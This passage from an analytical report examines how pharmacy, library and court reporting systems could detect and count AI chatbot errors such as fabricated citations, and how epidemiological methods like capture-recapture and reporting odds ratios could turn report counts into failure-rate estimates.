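Ontario's pharmacies must report both errors that reach a patient and near misses, which are errors that someone intercepts first. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *2025 AIMS Annual Data Report* counts 11,614 events from 2,358 pharmacies. Of these, 7,849 reached the patient, so almost a third were near misses. If the procarbazine order had gone to an Ontario pharmacy, the pharmacist would have had to record it.

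The Ontario College of Pharmacists updated its *AIMS Incident Management Platform Criteria for Pharmacies* (2026) in October, but the 15 mandatory fields still have no place for AI or other software. One field records whether the event involved any of five listed factors, such as a compounded medicine or a patient's transition between care settings. Another records contributing factors. The most common in 2025 was environmental distractions, such as noise and interruptions, and none of the ten leading factors mentions software.

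Ontario's error system records who discovered the problem, which is useful for judging pharmacists as a detection channel. If it also had a field for AI, its data could show how many AI errors are found by pharmacists and how many by patients.

| | California | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Error that reaches the patient | Must be reported | Must be reported |
| Error intercepted in time | No duty to report | Must be reported |
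| Field for AI | None | None |
| Where a pharmacist could mention AI | Technology question, narrative | Contributing factors, free-text description |
| Field for who discovered the error | None listed | Yes |
| Reports per reporting pharmacy | 3.9 in January–March 2026 | 4.9 in all of 2025 |

The pharmacies that reported in California sent almost as many reports in three months as those in Ontario sent in a year, even though Ontario also requires pharmacies to report near misses. The two groups may differ in size and type, but the gap more likely reflects differences in how readily staff report than a large difference in safety.

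Staff enter each event in their pharmacy's reporting platform, which sends selected data to a national repository run by ISMP Canada. From January 2027, the platforms must upload data daily. ISMP Canada looks for patterns and publishes bulletins, which pharmacies should discuss at quarterly meetings, according to the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *AIMS Program*. The College receives only aggregate figures.

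Some mandatory fields don't currently go to the repository, and the College's criteria don't list which ones. If the free-text description is one of them, ISMP Canada can't search it for mentions of ChatGPT or an AI scribe.

It is also unclear what a pharmacist should do about a patient who arrives with wrong advice from a chatbot. The pharmacy hasn't dispensed anything or made a mistake, so the pharmacist could reasonably correct the patient and record nothing.

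### No count, and a ranking that isn't one

Searches up to December 2026 found no count of AI errors that pharmacists have detected. They also found no drug information service (an office that answers clinicians' questions about medicines) that publishes a log of questions arising from AI answers. Hospitals or companies may hold such records, but the Californian and Ontario forms would make it difficult to count AI errors from pharmacy reports.

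In January 2026, ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots first among the year's health technology hazards. ECRI's experts draw on incident investigations, reporting databases and tests of medical devices (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). They choose the hazards they consider most urgent, which aren't necessarily the ones that cause the most frequent or severe incidents, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*.

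The ranking is therefore the expert judgement of people who see many safety reports. It is a good reason for hospitals to take the risks of chatbots seriously, but it does not include a failure rate. In one of ECRI's main examples, ECRI itself asked a chatbot about placing an electrode over a patient's shoulder blade during surgery, and the chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which risks burning the patient. ECRI also cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. This gives some idea of exposure, but ECRI has no corresponding number of errors.

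### Reporting faults in electronic prescribing

Pharmacists have reported errors from other people's software before. Electronic prescribing lets a doctor send a prescription straight to the pharmacy's computer. It largely eliminated illegible handwriting but introduced new errors, such as selecting the wrong item from a menu.

The Alliance for Patient Medication Safety ran a voluntary reporting system for pharmacies, Pharmacy Quality Commitment, which wasn't designed specifically for problems with electronic prescriptions. The Alliance then added the PEER Portal, where pharmacists and other health professionals could report those problems. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Electronic Prescribing Incidents* (2019) examined reports to both systems from the first half of the 2010s.

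To find relevant reports in the general system, the researchers removed duplicates and searched the free-text descriptions for keywords. They then filtered the results by prescription type and by whether equipment had contributed, which left 550 incidents. They acknowledge the search may have missed some. ISMP could search its narratives for AI in much the same way, but would find only cases where the pharmacist knew about the AI system and mentioned it.

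The PEER Portal held 589 reports, and only 54 of them (9.2%) described problems that had reached a patient. The other 535 described near misses or unsafe conditions, which pharmacies wouldn't have had to report under a duty like California's.

Problems with the directions for taking a medicine were the most common, followed by wrong quantities. Judging by the descriptions, some problems arose because prescribing programs filled in directions automatically or made it easy to choose the wrong form of a drug, such as metoprolol tartrate instead of metoprolol succinate. Others arose because the doctor's and the pharmacy's software used drug lists that didn't match. The researchers judged that three changes, including standard drug descriptions, might have prevented over half of the issues. Even a small set of reports can therefore help engineers find faults.

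The reports can't show how common those faults were, because pharmacists chose what to report. The 589 reports also cover several years in a country where doctors sent 1.74 billion electronic prescriptions in 2017 alone. The study doesn't establish whether software companies made the recommended changes.

A later case shows that a company can act quickly when a pharmacist contacts it directly. A clinical pharmacist on a hospital ward noticed two drugs on a patient's medication list that the patient wasn't taking and had no apparent reason to take. The next day she found four more on another patient's list, including a contraceptive. She had been checking the lists against the patients' prescriptions and illnesses, much as the pharmacist did with the procarbazine order. She reported the problem to the vendor of the hospital's electronic records.

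The vendor traced the error to a company that supplied pharmacy data. A fault in that company's connection had sent out potentially wrong information for about 24 hours, and the company notified clients across the United States, according to the Patient Safety Authority's *Uncovering a Health Record Error With a Nationwide Impact*. Two patients were enough to uncover the fault because the hospital knew whose software had filled in the lists, and the companies could investigate what that software had done the day before. By contrast, a pharmacist who hears about a chatbot's advice from a patient may know only the name of the app.

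## Tracing an error to an AI system and its version

When a librarian cannot find a reference, an AI system may have invented it or a person may have made a mistake. If it was an AI system, it could be any of dozens, and the librarian may not even know which app was used.

### Nonexistent works that people cited before chatbots

The publisher Elsevier invented a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton (2000), to show authors how to format references. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) reports that 398 papers in Web of Science, a large citation index, cited it. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and most of those were in a series whose template ended with the invented reference. Some authors evidently left it in when they replaced the template's text with their own. By 2019 the count had passed 500, according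 to *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019).

Authors also copy errors from databases. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences and found 16 that cited a machine learning paper called "AugMix" under the same wrong title. It traced the probable cause to OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, whose "cite" button supplied that title. Other errors have no known origin. For example, a 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but that conference's proceedings contain no such paper.

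These older errors make it hard to blame AI for any one reference. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of each year's papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid citation, and in 2025 the share rose to 1.61%. If the earlier average of 0.89% would have continued without AI, then AI accounts for at most about 45% of the affected papers from 2025, and ordinary error is the more likely explanation for one picked at random. AI's true share could be higher, because some authors were already using chatbots in 2023 and 2024. Xu and colleagues suspect AI more strongly when one paper has several invalid citations, but accept that they can't attribute any individual case to it without direct evidence.

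Many references that fail an automatic search are real. The software that Xu and colleagues used flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand and found that 1,301 were real works, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 603 (24%) were untraceable. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which investigators counted a reference as nonexistent only after looking for it in the journal, volume and pages it gave. To save time, they did this only for articles with at least two untraceable references, so they missed articles with just one.

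False alarms also occur in software, where checking that a package exists only requires looking up its name in a public registry. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. A recheck of the results lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, because some of the names counted as invented came from correct code for real packages, and others belonged to packages missing from an outdated list.

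### A nonexistent paper with 43 citations

In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) investigated a paper that Google Scholar listed with 43 citations. The paper did not exist, but its supposed authors had published real work on similar subjects. Tay found that some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, though many people would have blamed a chatbot for the false reference.

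A person could have produced the original error by merging two similar papers or misremembering a title. Tay points out that the citing papers came from very poor sources, so their dates may be wrong too, and the case doesn't prove that a human made the error. It still shows that the number of citations can't be used as evidence that the paper exists.

Google Scholar listed the paper as a "[CITATION]", its label for entries created from reference lists alone. These entries are useful for real works that it hasn't indexed, such as old printed books. Tay suspects that several papers have to cite the same work before an entry appears, though Google Scholar's exact rule isn't known. Authors can then find the entry and cite the work, which adds to its citation count.

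From there, the false record can spread to places that librarians trust more. Some journal and e-book platforms turn each reference into a link to the reader's own library. For a nonexistent work, the link can open what looks like an ordinary catalogue record, with a button to request the item. Indexes can also match an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title and credit that paper with a citation it never received. Unlike Google Scholar, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar apparently don't create entries for references they can't match.

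AI systems that search the web can be misled in the same way. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised that the paper was fake, but only by finding a social media post about it.

The effect on an existence check is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the share of references that are real, *s* the share of real works that a search finds, and *f* the share of nonexistent works that it also seems to find, because an index lists them. If the search finds something, the chance that the work is real is:

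P(real | found) = p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)·f]

Suppose half the references a librarian checks are real, and a search finds 98% of the real ones. If no index lists a fake, every reference found will be real, but if indexes list 10% of the fakes, about 1 in 11 of the references found will be fake. The librarian can avoid this by accepting only the full text or the publisher's own page, but will then fail to confirm more of the real works that are old or obscure.

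A citation that predates chatbots can show that no chatbot invented a work, but a chatbot may still have recommended it to the patron. For a developer, inventing a title and repeating one are different faults. A title invented from memory indicates a problem with how the model was trained or with when it searches, while a title copied from a web page means the model did search but relied on a bad source.

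### What a developer needs to investigate

To find the cause of an error, a developer first has to know which system produced it. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), AI companies said they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location, which matters for local laws. "Claude", for example, can mean several models, each with more than one version and mode. People reach them through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

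In the test by Topaz and colleagues, the share of answers that named a nonexistent paper ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models.

Settings can also affect the error rate, sometimes unexpectedly. When Xu and colleagues switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5's share of invalid references rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. They reached their models through a reseller and warn that its switches may not have activated OpenAI's full search tools. If so, someone using the ChatGPT website with search on could have had very different results from someone using nominally the same model and settings elsewhere.

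The developer also needs the exact prompt. Naser found that asking for "recent and influential" references instead of "seminal and foundational" ones raised the share of unmatched references by 19 percentage points, and that all ten models did worse on recent work. A patron who only remembers asking for "some articles" can't report which kind they requested.

The AI system's full answer is useful because it may contain a warning that the patron ignored, or links that show whether the system ran a search. The date helps identify the version because companies replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

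Researchers who run their own tests can record most of the details that identify an AI system and its version. For each of five models, Churilov recorded the access point, the version identifier returned with its answers, the reasoning setting if there was one, and two settings that control how much the model's wording varies. But one of the five identifiers was "deepseek-chat", a general name that DeepSeek can reassign to a different version at any time.

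### Which tools lawyers named

An intermediary usually has only the reference and perhaps the patron's memory of where it came from. Judges should be able to learn more, since they can order a lawyer to explain. But in October 2025, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases from Charlotin's database in which lawyers had filed suspected or confirmed AI errors, and the tool was identified in only 34.

Of those 34 cases, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's AI tools, five Claude, four Copilot, and three each Gemini and Lexis. Eight other products appeared once each. These figures add up to 47 because some lawyers had used several tools, and in those cases knowing which tools they used isn't enough to identify the one that made the error.

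The figure for ChatGPT is very uncertain even for these 114 cases. Its share was between 16%, if none of the 80 cases without a named tool involved it, and 86%, if all of them did. Lawyers may also name ChatGPT more readily than a less familiar product, or use its name for chatbots in general.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with each tool. Suppose they used ChatGPT for 9,000 briefs and Claude for 1,000. The 18 ChatGPT cases and five Claude cases would then mean error rates of 0.2% and 0.5%. If they used each tool for 5,000 briefs, the rates would be 0.36% and 0.1%, and the ranking would reverse. Pfefferkorn concludes only that ChatGPT was the most common tool among the cases that named one, which the data support.

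The ChatGPT category is also too broad for a developer to act on. It covers court orders from June 2023 to October 2025, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's models several times in that period, so the count can combine errors from different models. It also includes law firms' in-house versions and Ghostwriter Legal, an app that runs on ChatGPT. Copilot has its own category, although Microsoft has used OpenAI's models in it, so errors from the same model can be counted under different products.

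### Asking for the conversation

The simplest way to recover the missing details is to ask the patron for the conversation. Many chatbots keep a history, and some let users share a conversation by link. The saved conversation contains the prompt and the full answer, which no later test can reconstruct. It may not show the exact version or the settings, but the developer could probably look those up in its records if the patron agreed and hadn't deleted the conversation.

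The patron has to cooperate, and may have good reasons not to. A conversation about a medical question or a legal dispute can contain far more than the reference. Patrons who already get defensive when asked whether they used ChatGPT are unlikely to share everything they typed. A copy of only the relevant question and answer, with the date and the product's name, would be less intrusive and almost as useful, though weaker evidence than a link because anyone can edit copied text.

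This works only if the patron used the AI system themselves. When a fabricated reference comes from a published article, the article's author has the record of the conversation.

### Traces in the text and the web address

Some AI systems leave their names in the web addresses they give. According to Wikipedia's editors' guide "Signs of AI writing", ChatGPT may add "utm_source=chatgpt.com" to the end of an address, and Copilot and Grok have similar markers. Gemini and Claude add them less often, so a tally of markers would undercount those two.

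According to the guide, ChatGPT's marker is nearly conclusive evidence that someone used ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the surrounding text, since some editors use it only to find sources for text they already have. The marker also doesn't identify the version. ChatGPT adds the marker to the web addresses of its sources, so it is more likely to appear in a citation to a real web page than in one to an invented journal article, which often has no web address.

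A similar trace appeared in the US government's 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which cited studies that don't exist. PolitiFact notes that some of its web addresses contained "oaicite", text that ChatGPT users have seen in their own output. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, said it was impossible to know definitively whether AI had been used, though the report resembled cases where it had (Law360's *MAHA Report's Fake Citations a Red Flag for Experts*). His caution fits the references without the marker better than those with it, because the marker is hard to explain unless someone used ChatGPT.

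Without a marker, an error that looks like a chatbot's may have another cause. In 2020, a Wikipedia list of Disney television films cited an article about rat livers. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing explains that such errors, which involve very low article numbers in the medical database PubMed, generally have causes other than chatbots.

Google has also tested a watermark in Gemini's answers, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can detect. Detection needs a reasonably long passage, but a patron who copies out one reference brings the librarian perhaps only 20 words.

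The type of error is another possible clue, but it can mislead. Naser found that 37% of GPT-5-mini's unmatched references, and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, were only loosely based on real papers, compared with 1–3% for nearly every other model. All ten models received the same prompts, but the two GPT-5 models made far fewer errors overall, so they produced only about 27% of the loosely based references in the study, by a rough calculation from Naser's figures. A librarian who suspected OpenAI after seeing such a reference would usually be wrong.

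The mix of errors also depends on how researchers find them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classified 66 of 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, as wholly invented, whereas only 6% of Naser's unmatched references resembled nothing in the databases.

### Asking the model again

An investigator could ask several models the patron's question and see which one produces the same reference. This is unlikely to work well, because a model seldom has its own set of made-up references that it repeats.

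Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for references on 40 computer science topics, and repeated each request several times with the same settings. They measured how often titles recurred:

stability = 1 − (distinct titles / all titles)

GPT-5's fabricated references had an average score of 0.04, so 100 of them contained about 96 different titles. DeepSeek's repeated the most, with a score of 0.23, or about 77 different titles per 100. Real references repeated much more often, with scores of 0.51 for GPT-5 and 0.58 for DeepSeek. These scores are higher than they look because each request ran only four to 12 times, so a model that gave an identical list every time would score between 0.75 and 0.92.

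Naser ran each prompt three times and found the same pattern: 88.9% of the references that a model gave in two or more runs matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those it gave in only one. A reference that recurs is therefore probably real, although some recurring references had no match.

Models don't often repeat a fabrication, even when the earlier answer is still in the conversation. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test with several questions per conversation, GPT-5 gave 299 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 16 of them (5%) later. With extended reasoning, it repeated 9%. The later questions were follow-ups that didn't ask for the same references again, so these rates probably understate how often repeating the original question would reproduce the error.

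Suppose a model reproduces a particular fabricated reference in 5% of attempts. An investigator who asks ten times has a 40% chance of seeing it. If the investigator initially thought this model and another were equally likely to be responsible, ten failures would lower the probability that it was this model only from 50% to about 37%, even assuming that this model would never produce the reference if the other one was responsible. These figures also assume that the investigator has the original prompt and that the developer still offers the same version.

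A success would be more informative, but not conclusive. The closest evidence comes from invented names of software packages. In a 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. But when Churilov repeated the study with newer models, all five of the 2026 models invented the same 104 names. Package names are short and describe what the software does, so models can easily arrive at the same one independently. Two models are much less likely to invent the same full citation, with authors, year and pages, by coincidence.

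The investigator should leave the suspect reference out of the prompt, because the model may repeat it. Asking a chatbot whether the reference is real is also unreliable. When Xu and colleagues gave the same 13 models 100 references to judge, half of them valid, the models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. Newer models may do better, but a librarian would still need to look for the work itself.

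Because fabrications rarely recur, two patrons who ask for the same nonexistent book probably got the title from the same source, such as the 2025 summer reading list or a false index entry. Finding that source is often easier than identifying the model, and the person who compiled it may still have the AI conversation that produced the title.

### One request, from the chatbot to the library

AskAway gives "The African American Dream: A Conceptual Framework" as an example of a nonexistent article. Suppose that one Monday evening a student asked a free chatbot for recent articles on the subject, and the chatbot listed eight without running a search. The student copied three, including this one, into a notes file and requested it through interlibrary loan a week later.

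The request form asks for the author, title, journal, year, volume and pages, and the student fills in every field. Staff look in the journal, find no such article and cancel the request. If they record anything more than "citation not verified", it is because someone decided to contact the student. What they could learn depends on how far they get:

| Detail | From the request form | From the student's memory | From the saved conversation |
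|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Complete | Complete, from the notes file | Complete, with the seven others |
| Product | Missing | Probably | Yes |
| Model and version | Missing | Unlikely | Perhaps a general name |
| Whether it searched | Missing | Unlikely | Probably, from any links |
| Date of the answer | Missing; only the request is dated | "Last week" | Often |
| Prompt | Missing | A paraphrase | Exact wording |
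| Full answer | Missing | Missing | Yes |

The request form contains only the reference the student wanted most, but the other seven would help even without the system's version. If five of them don't exist either, a typing error is no longer a plausible explanation, and the developer can see how the system handled the whole question.

The student might instead have found the article in an e-book's reference list and clicked the link to the library. Tay describes how such a link can lead to a record that looks ready to request. The request form could then arrive fully filled in from a student who had never used a chatbot. Staff would have to ask the e-book's author where the reference came from.

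## From counts of reports to estimates of failure rates

Even if every report named the AI system and its version, the number of reports would not show how often that system fabricates, because that number also depends on how many people use the system and how many of its fabrications someone notices and reports.

### What determines the number of reports

The expected number of reports is a product of five numbers:

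reports = answers × share with a fabrication × chance of reaching an intermediary × chance of recognition × chance of reporting

Each chance applies only to the fabrications that got through the step before.

In an invented example, a model gives 1,000,000 answers in a year, and 2% of them (20,000) contain a fabrication. Intermediaries see 1% of these 20,000 answers (200), recognise the fabrication in 60% of those (120), and report 5% of the ones they recognise, so the developer gets six reports.

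The next year, the developer halves the fabrication rate to 1%. A library association also publicises a reporting form, which triples the chance that a recognised fabrication is reported, to 15%. Now 10,000 answers contain a fabrication, 100 of these reach intermediaries, who recognise 60, and the developer gets nine reports. The number of reports has risen by half even though the model fabricates half as often.

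Such small numbers also vary by chance. If the developer receives six reports a year on average, the number will be from two to 11 in about 96% of years.

The developer could estimate the number of fabrications by dividing the six reports by each of the three chances in turn, which gives 20,000. But nobody knows these chances for AI fabrications. If each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true number could be anywhere between 2,500 and 160,000.

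Public health agencies face the same problem, because many people with an infection never see a doctor, and doctors don't report every case. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an agency receives 1,000 reports. If doctors report 55% of the infected patients they see, they saw about 1,800. If 60% of people with symptoms see a doctor, about 3,000 people had symptoms, and if 90% of infections cause symptoms, there were about 3,300 infections.

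Real multipliers are much less certain. For salmonella in the United Kingdom, the studies that Gibbons and colleagues reviewed estimated between 3.2 and 40 infections per reported case. For Portugal, two studies estimated the multiplier from infections among returning Swedish travellers and got 378 and 2,083.

The multiplier also depends on how severe the illness is. In Australia, it was about 1.8 for people who had bloody diarrhoea for at least five days, but 143 for those who had a milder illness for a day or two. The multiplier for AI errors probably varies with severity too, since a librarian who spends an afternoon looking for an invented article is more likely to report it than one who corrects a wrong page number in a minute. A single multiplier for all AI errors would therefore be misleading.

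The calculation also assumes that each fabrication produces at most one report. The invented summer reading list did not fit this assumption, because one AI error led to requests at many libraries. Anyone counting reports therefore needs to group those with the same origin first.

### How much goes unreported in medicine

The best measurements of the chance that someone will report a problem come from drug safety. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can send regulators voluntary reports of suspected side effects, called spontaneous reports. Researchers can compare these with the side effects they find by following patients closely.

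*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. Each report represents between five and six side effects at 82% and 50 at 98%, so the number of side effects estimated from the same reports varies about ninefold even within that middle half. Most of these studies are now more than 20 years old, but the more recent *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown.

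People report serious side effects somewhat more often, but not reliably. In the 19 studies of specific serious reactions, the median share that went unreported was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

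The share of side effects that gets reported can vary widely even within one group of drugs. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared the number of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration with the number of side effects expected from prescriptions and published rates. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the reported share ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the drug and the side effect. For some other drugs it exceeded 100%, which means the expected number was too low or some reports were duplicates or mistaken.

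Publicity can also raise the number of reports quickly. In 2017, a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox went on sale in France amid heavy media coverage. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* reports that French patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, most of them for the new formula. At the Nice drug safety centre, 1,372 of the 1,544 patient reports that researchers reviewed concerned Levothyrox. The researchers found no pharmacological explanation for the increase. A widely read story about one chatbot could similarly fill a register with reports about that chatbot.

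These percentages don't apply directly to libraries or courts, but they suggest that the 5% in the invented example is plausible and perhaps even too high, since doctors have had official reporting systems for decades.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Exposure is the number of times an error could have occurred. If a model's fabrications double while its use triples, any one answer is less likely to contain a fabrication than before. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and then comparing their trends.

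An analyst starts with a precise question in the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For libraries, the question could be "Among interlibrary loan requests that patrons took from a chatbot, how many cite a work that doesn't exist per year?"

The analyst then looks for the best available evidence. A complete official count is best, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then by a range from experts. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or if they can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate. The two trends lead to one of four labels:

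| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If a trend is too uncertain or too close to flat, the result is "Unclassifiable".

Mengesha and colleagues applied this to conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They estimated that 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations were harmful in 2024, and 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, but the label is "Mitigating" because their share fell from 60% to 33%.

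Counts from incident databases would have been of little use here. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news stories, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because some entries cover many cases, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many harms each represented. Their total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described general patterns. In a similar database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 after removing duplicates and general stories.

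The estimated fall from 60% to 33% depends heavily on one company's figures. OpenAI had published how often its models gave undesirable answers in difficult conversations about self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues applied those rates to all chatbots and multiplied them by the number of conversations. Their harm-per-exposure trend is therefore OpenAI's test result, adjusted for how many people used chatbots each month. An estimate of fabricated references that multiplied a benchmark's error rate by the number of users would have the same problem, because its trend in the failure rate would only repeat the benchmark.

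They also ran a simulation that allowed the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The result was "Mitigating" in 58.6% of runs, "Unclassifiable" in 31.6% and "Escalating" in 9.8%. These percentages are rough because the uncertainty factors are themselves rough judgements.

The label for the court data depends heavily on exposure. Charlotin's database recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026 and 376 for the third. If the number of filings written with AI grew by 20% in that time (an invented figure), cases per filing fell by about a third, and the label is "Mitigating". If it shrank by 25%, cases per filing rose by about 9%, and the label is "Concentrating". Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, so the label should probably be "Unclassifiable".

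If intermediaries report 5% of the fabrications they recognise in both years, the unreported 95% makes the absolute numbers too low but doesn't affect the trend. In the invented example, though, the chance of reporting tripled between the two years, so an analyst who assumed it was constant would conclude that the fabrication rate had risen by half when it had actually halved.

The German study attributes much of the growth in the European Medicines Agency's database to non-serious reports from patients and other members of the public after the law changed in 2012. In AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public attention can inflate the number of incidents people submit to databases. As AI becomes routine, journalists may cover individual incidents less, and the count may fall even if the errors continue.

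*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes two corrections. The first adjusts for delay. If a database usually has only 80% of a quarter's cases by a given date, dividing the current count by 0.8 estimates the eventual total. This would suit Charlotin's database, where many older decisions arrived late. The second uses Google search data to measure public attention, so that a rise in reports caused by publicity isn't mistaken for a rise in risk. This correction is harder to get right because people also search more when a problem is getting worse, so it could remove part of a real increase.

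Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't identify new ways AI causes harm. An analyst has to name the risk event before counting it.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

When two organisations compile lists of the same kind of case, the overlap can help estimate how many cases both have missed. Ecologists count wild animals this way. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many of a new catch have marks.

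If list A has N_A cases, list B has N_B and both lists share N_AB, the estimated total is:

N = N_A × N_B / N_AB

In June 2026, UNC Law Library counted 889 decisions with the Lexis notice about fabricated authorities and 797 with Westlaw's. The library doesn't say how many decisions are on both lists, but this example assumes 700. Lexis would then have flagged 700 of Westlaw's 797 decisions, or about 88%. If it also flagged 88% of all such decisions, the total is 889 × 797 / 700, or about 1,012. The two lists together contain 986 different decisions, so both companies would have missed about 26.

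*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for the formula:

- Being on one list must not make a case more or less likely to be on the other.
- Researchers must be able to match the same case across the lists.
- Every case must have the same chance of getting onto a given list.
- The population must stay the same while both lists are compiled. Here, that means counting decisions up to the same date.

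The legal lists probably don't meet the condition that every case has the same chance. UNC Law Library's breakdown, which includes figures from Charlotin's database at the start of June, suggests that both companies find federal decisions more easily than state ones:

| | Lexis | Westlaw | Charlotin (US cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 673 | 645 | about 720 |
| State (including territories for Lexis and Westlaw) | 216 | 152 | about 340 |
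| Total | 889 | 797 | 1,058 |

Charlotin's 1,058 cases exceed the estimated total of 1,012. The excess doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because his criteria differ from those of the two companies, but it is a good reason to estimate federal and state decisions separately. If 600 of the 700 shared decisions were federal and 100 were from state courts, the estimates would be about 724 federal decisions and 328 state ones, or 1,052 in all. These overlaps are made up, so the close match with Charlotin's total isn't evidence for 1,052. The example does show that combining decisions that are easy to find with ones that are hard to find can make the estimated total too low.

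Dependence between the lists can cause a much larger error. Editors at both companies presumably notice a decision that discusses fake citations at length more easily than one that mentions them in a footnote. Suppose there were really 1,500 decisions. If the two companies found decisions independently, their lists would share about 472. If both mostly found the conspicuous ones, the lists could easily share 700, and the formula would still give 1,012, missing almost a third of the decisions.

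The formula can also overestimate the total if each company covers courts that the other doesn't, because the overlap is then smaller. Poor matching has the same effect. If researchers failed to match 50 of the 700 shared decisions because the case names differed, the estimate would rise from 1,012 to 1,090.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compares registers of work deaths in Norway, points out that researchers with only two lists can't directly test whether the lists are independent. It gives an example of dependence: if the police and the labour inspectorate know that a death happened at work, the doctor who examines the body probably knows too, and is more likely to record it as work-related. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. Charlotin's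 database could be the third source for court decisions, but he also finds cases through searches and referrals, so all three lists may miss the same inconspicuous cases.

Even with perfectly independent lists, the method would estimate only the number of decisions in which a court discussed fabricated authorities. An invented case that nobody noticed in a brief could not appear on any list. Gibbons and colleagues note that overlapping medical records likewise can't reveal people with a disease who never sought care. To estimate the number of undetected fabrications, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings.

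### Finding unusual errors with the reporting odds ratio

Drug regulators often have far more reports than they can read closely. By March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration's database held 32.8 million, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System*. To decide which reports to investigate first, analysts look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

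The same calculation could work for AI models. Suppose a register has 500 reports, 100 of them about one model. Of those 100, 30 concern invented archive documents, compared with 40 of the 400 reports about all other models:

| | Invented archive documents | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All other models | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds for model A by the odds for the others:

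ROR = (30 / 70) / (40 / 360) ≈ 3.9

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 6.6. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule for drugs, under which an analyst flags a combination if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports. Model A easily meets both conditions.

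The flag means someone should read the 30 reports. They might show that model A invents catalogue numbers when asked about wartime records, which would be useful to the developer. Or they might all come from one archive whose staff had just attended a workshop on AI errors.

The ratio is practical because it can be calculated without exposure data, but for the same reason it can't measure risk. If model A gave 10 million answers and the others gave 4 million, model A would have three reports of invented documents per million answers and the others would have ten, yet the ratio would still be 3.9. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using it to compare the safety of two drugs, and ranking AI models by it would be just as unreliable.

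The ratio can also rise because a model has improved. If the developer fixed most of model A's other errors and reports of those errors fell from 70 to 20, the ratio would rise from 3.9 to 13.5, although the model invented as many archive documents as before.

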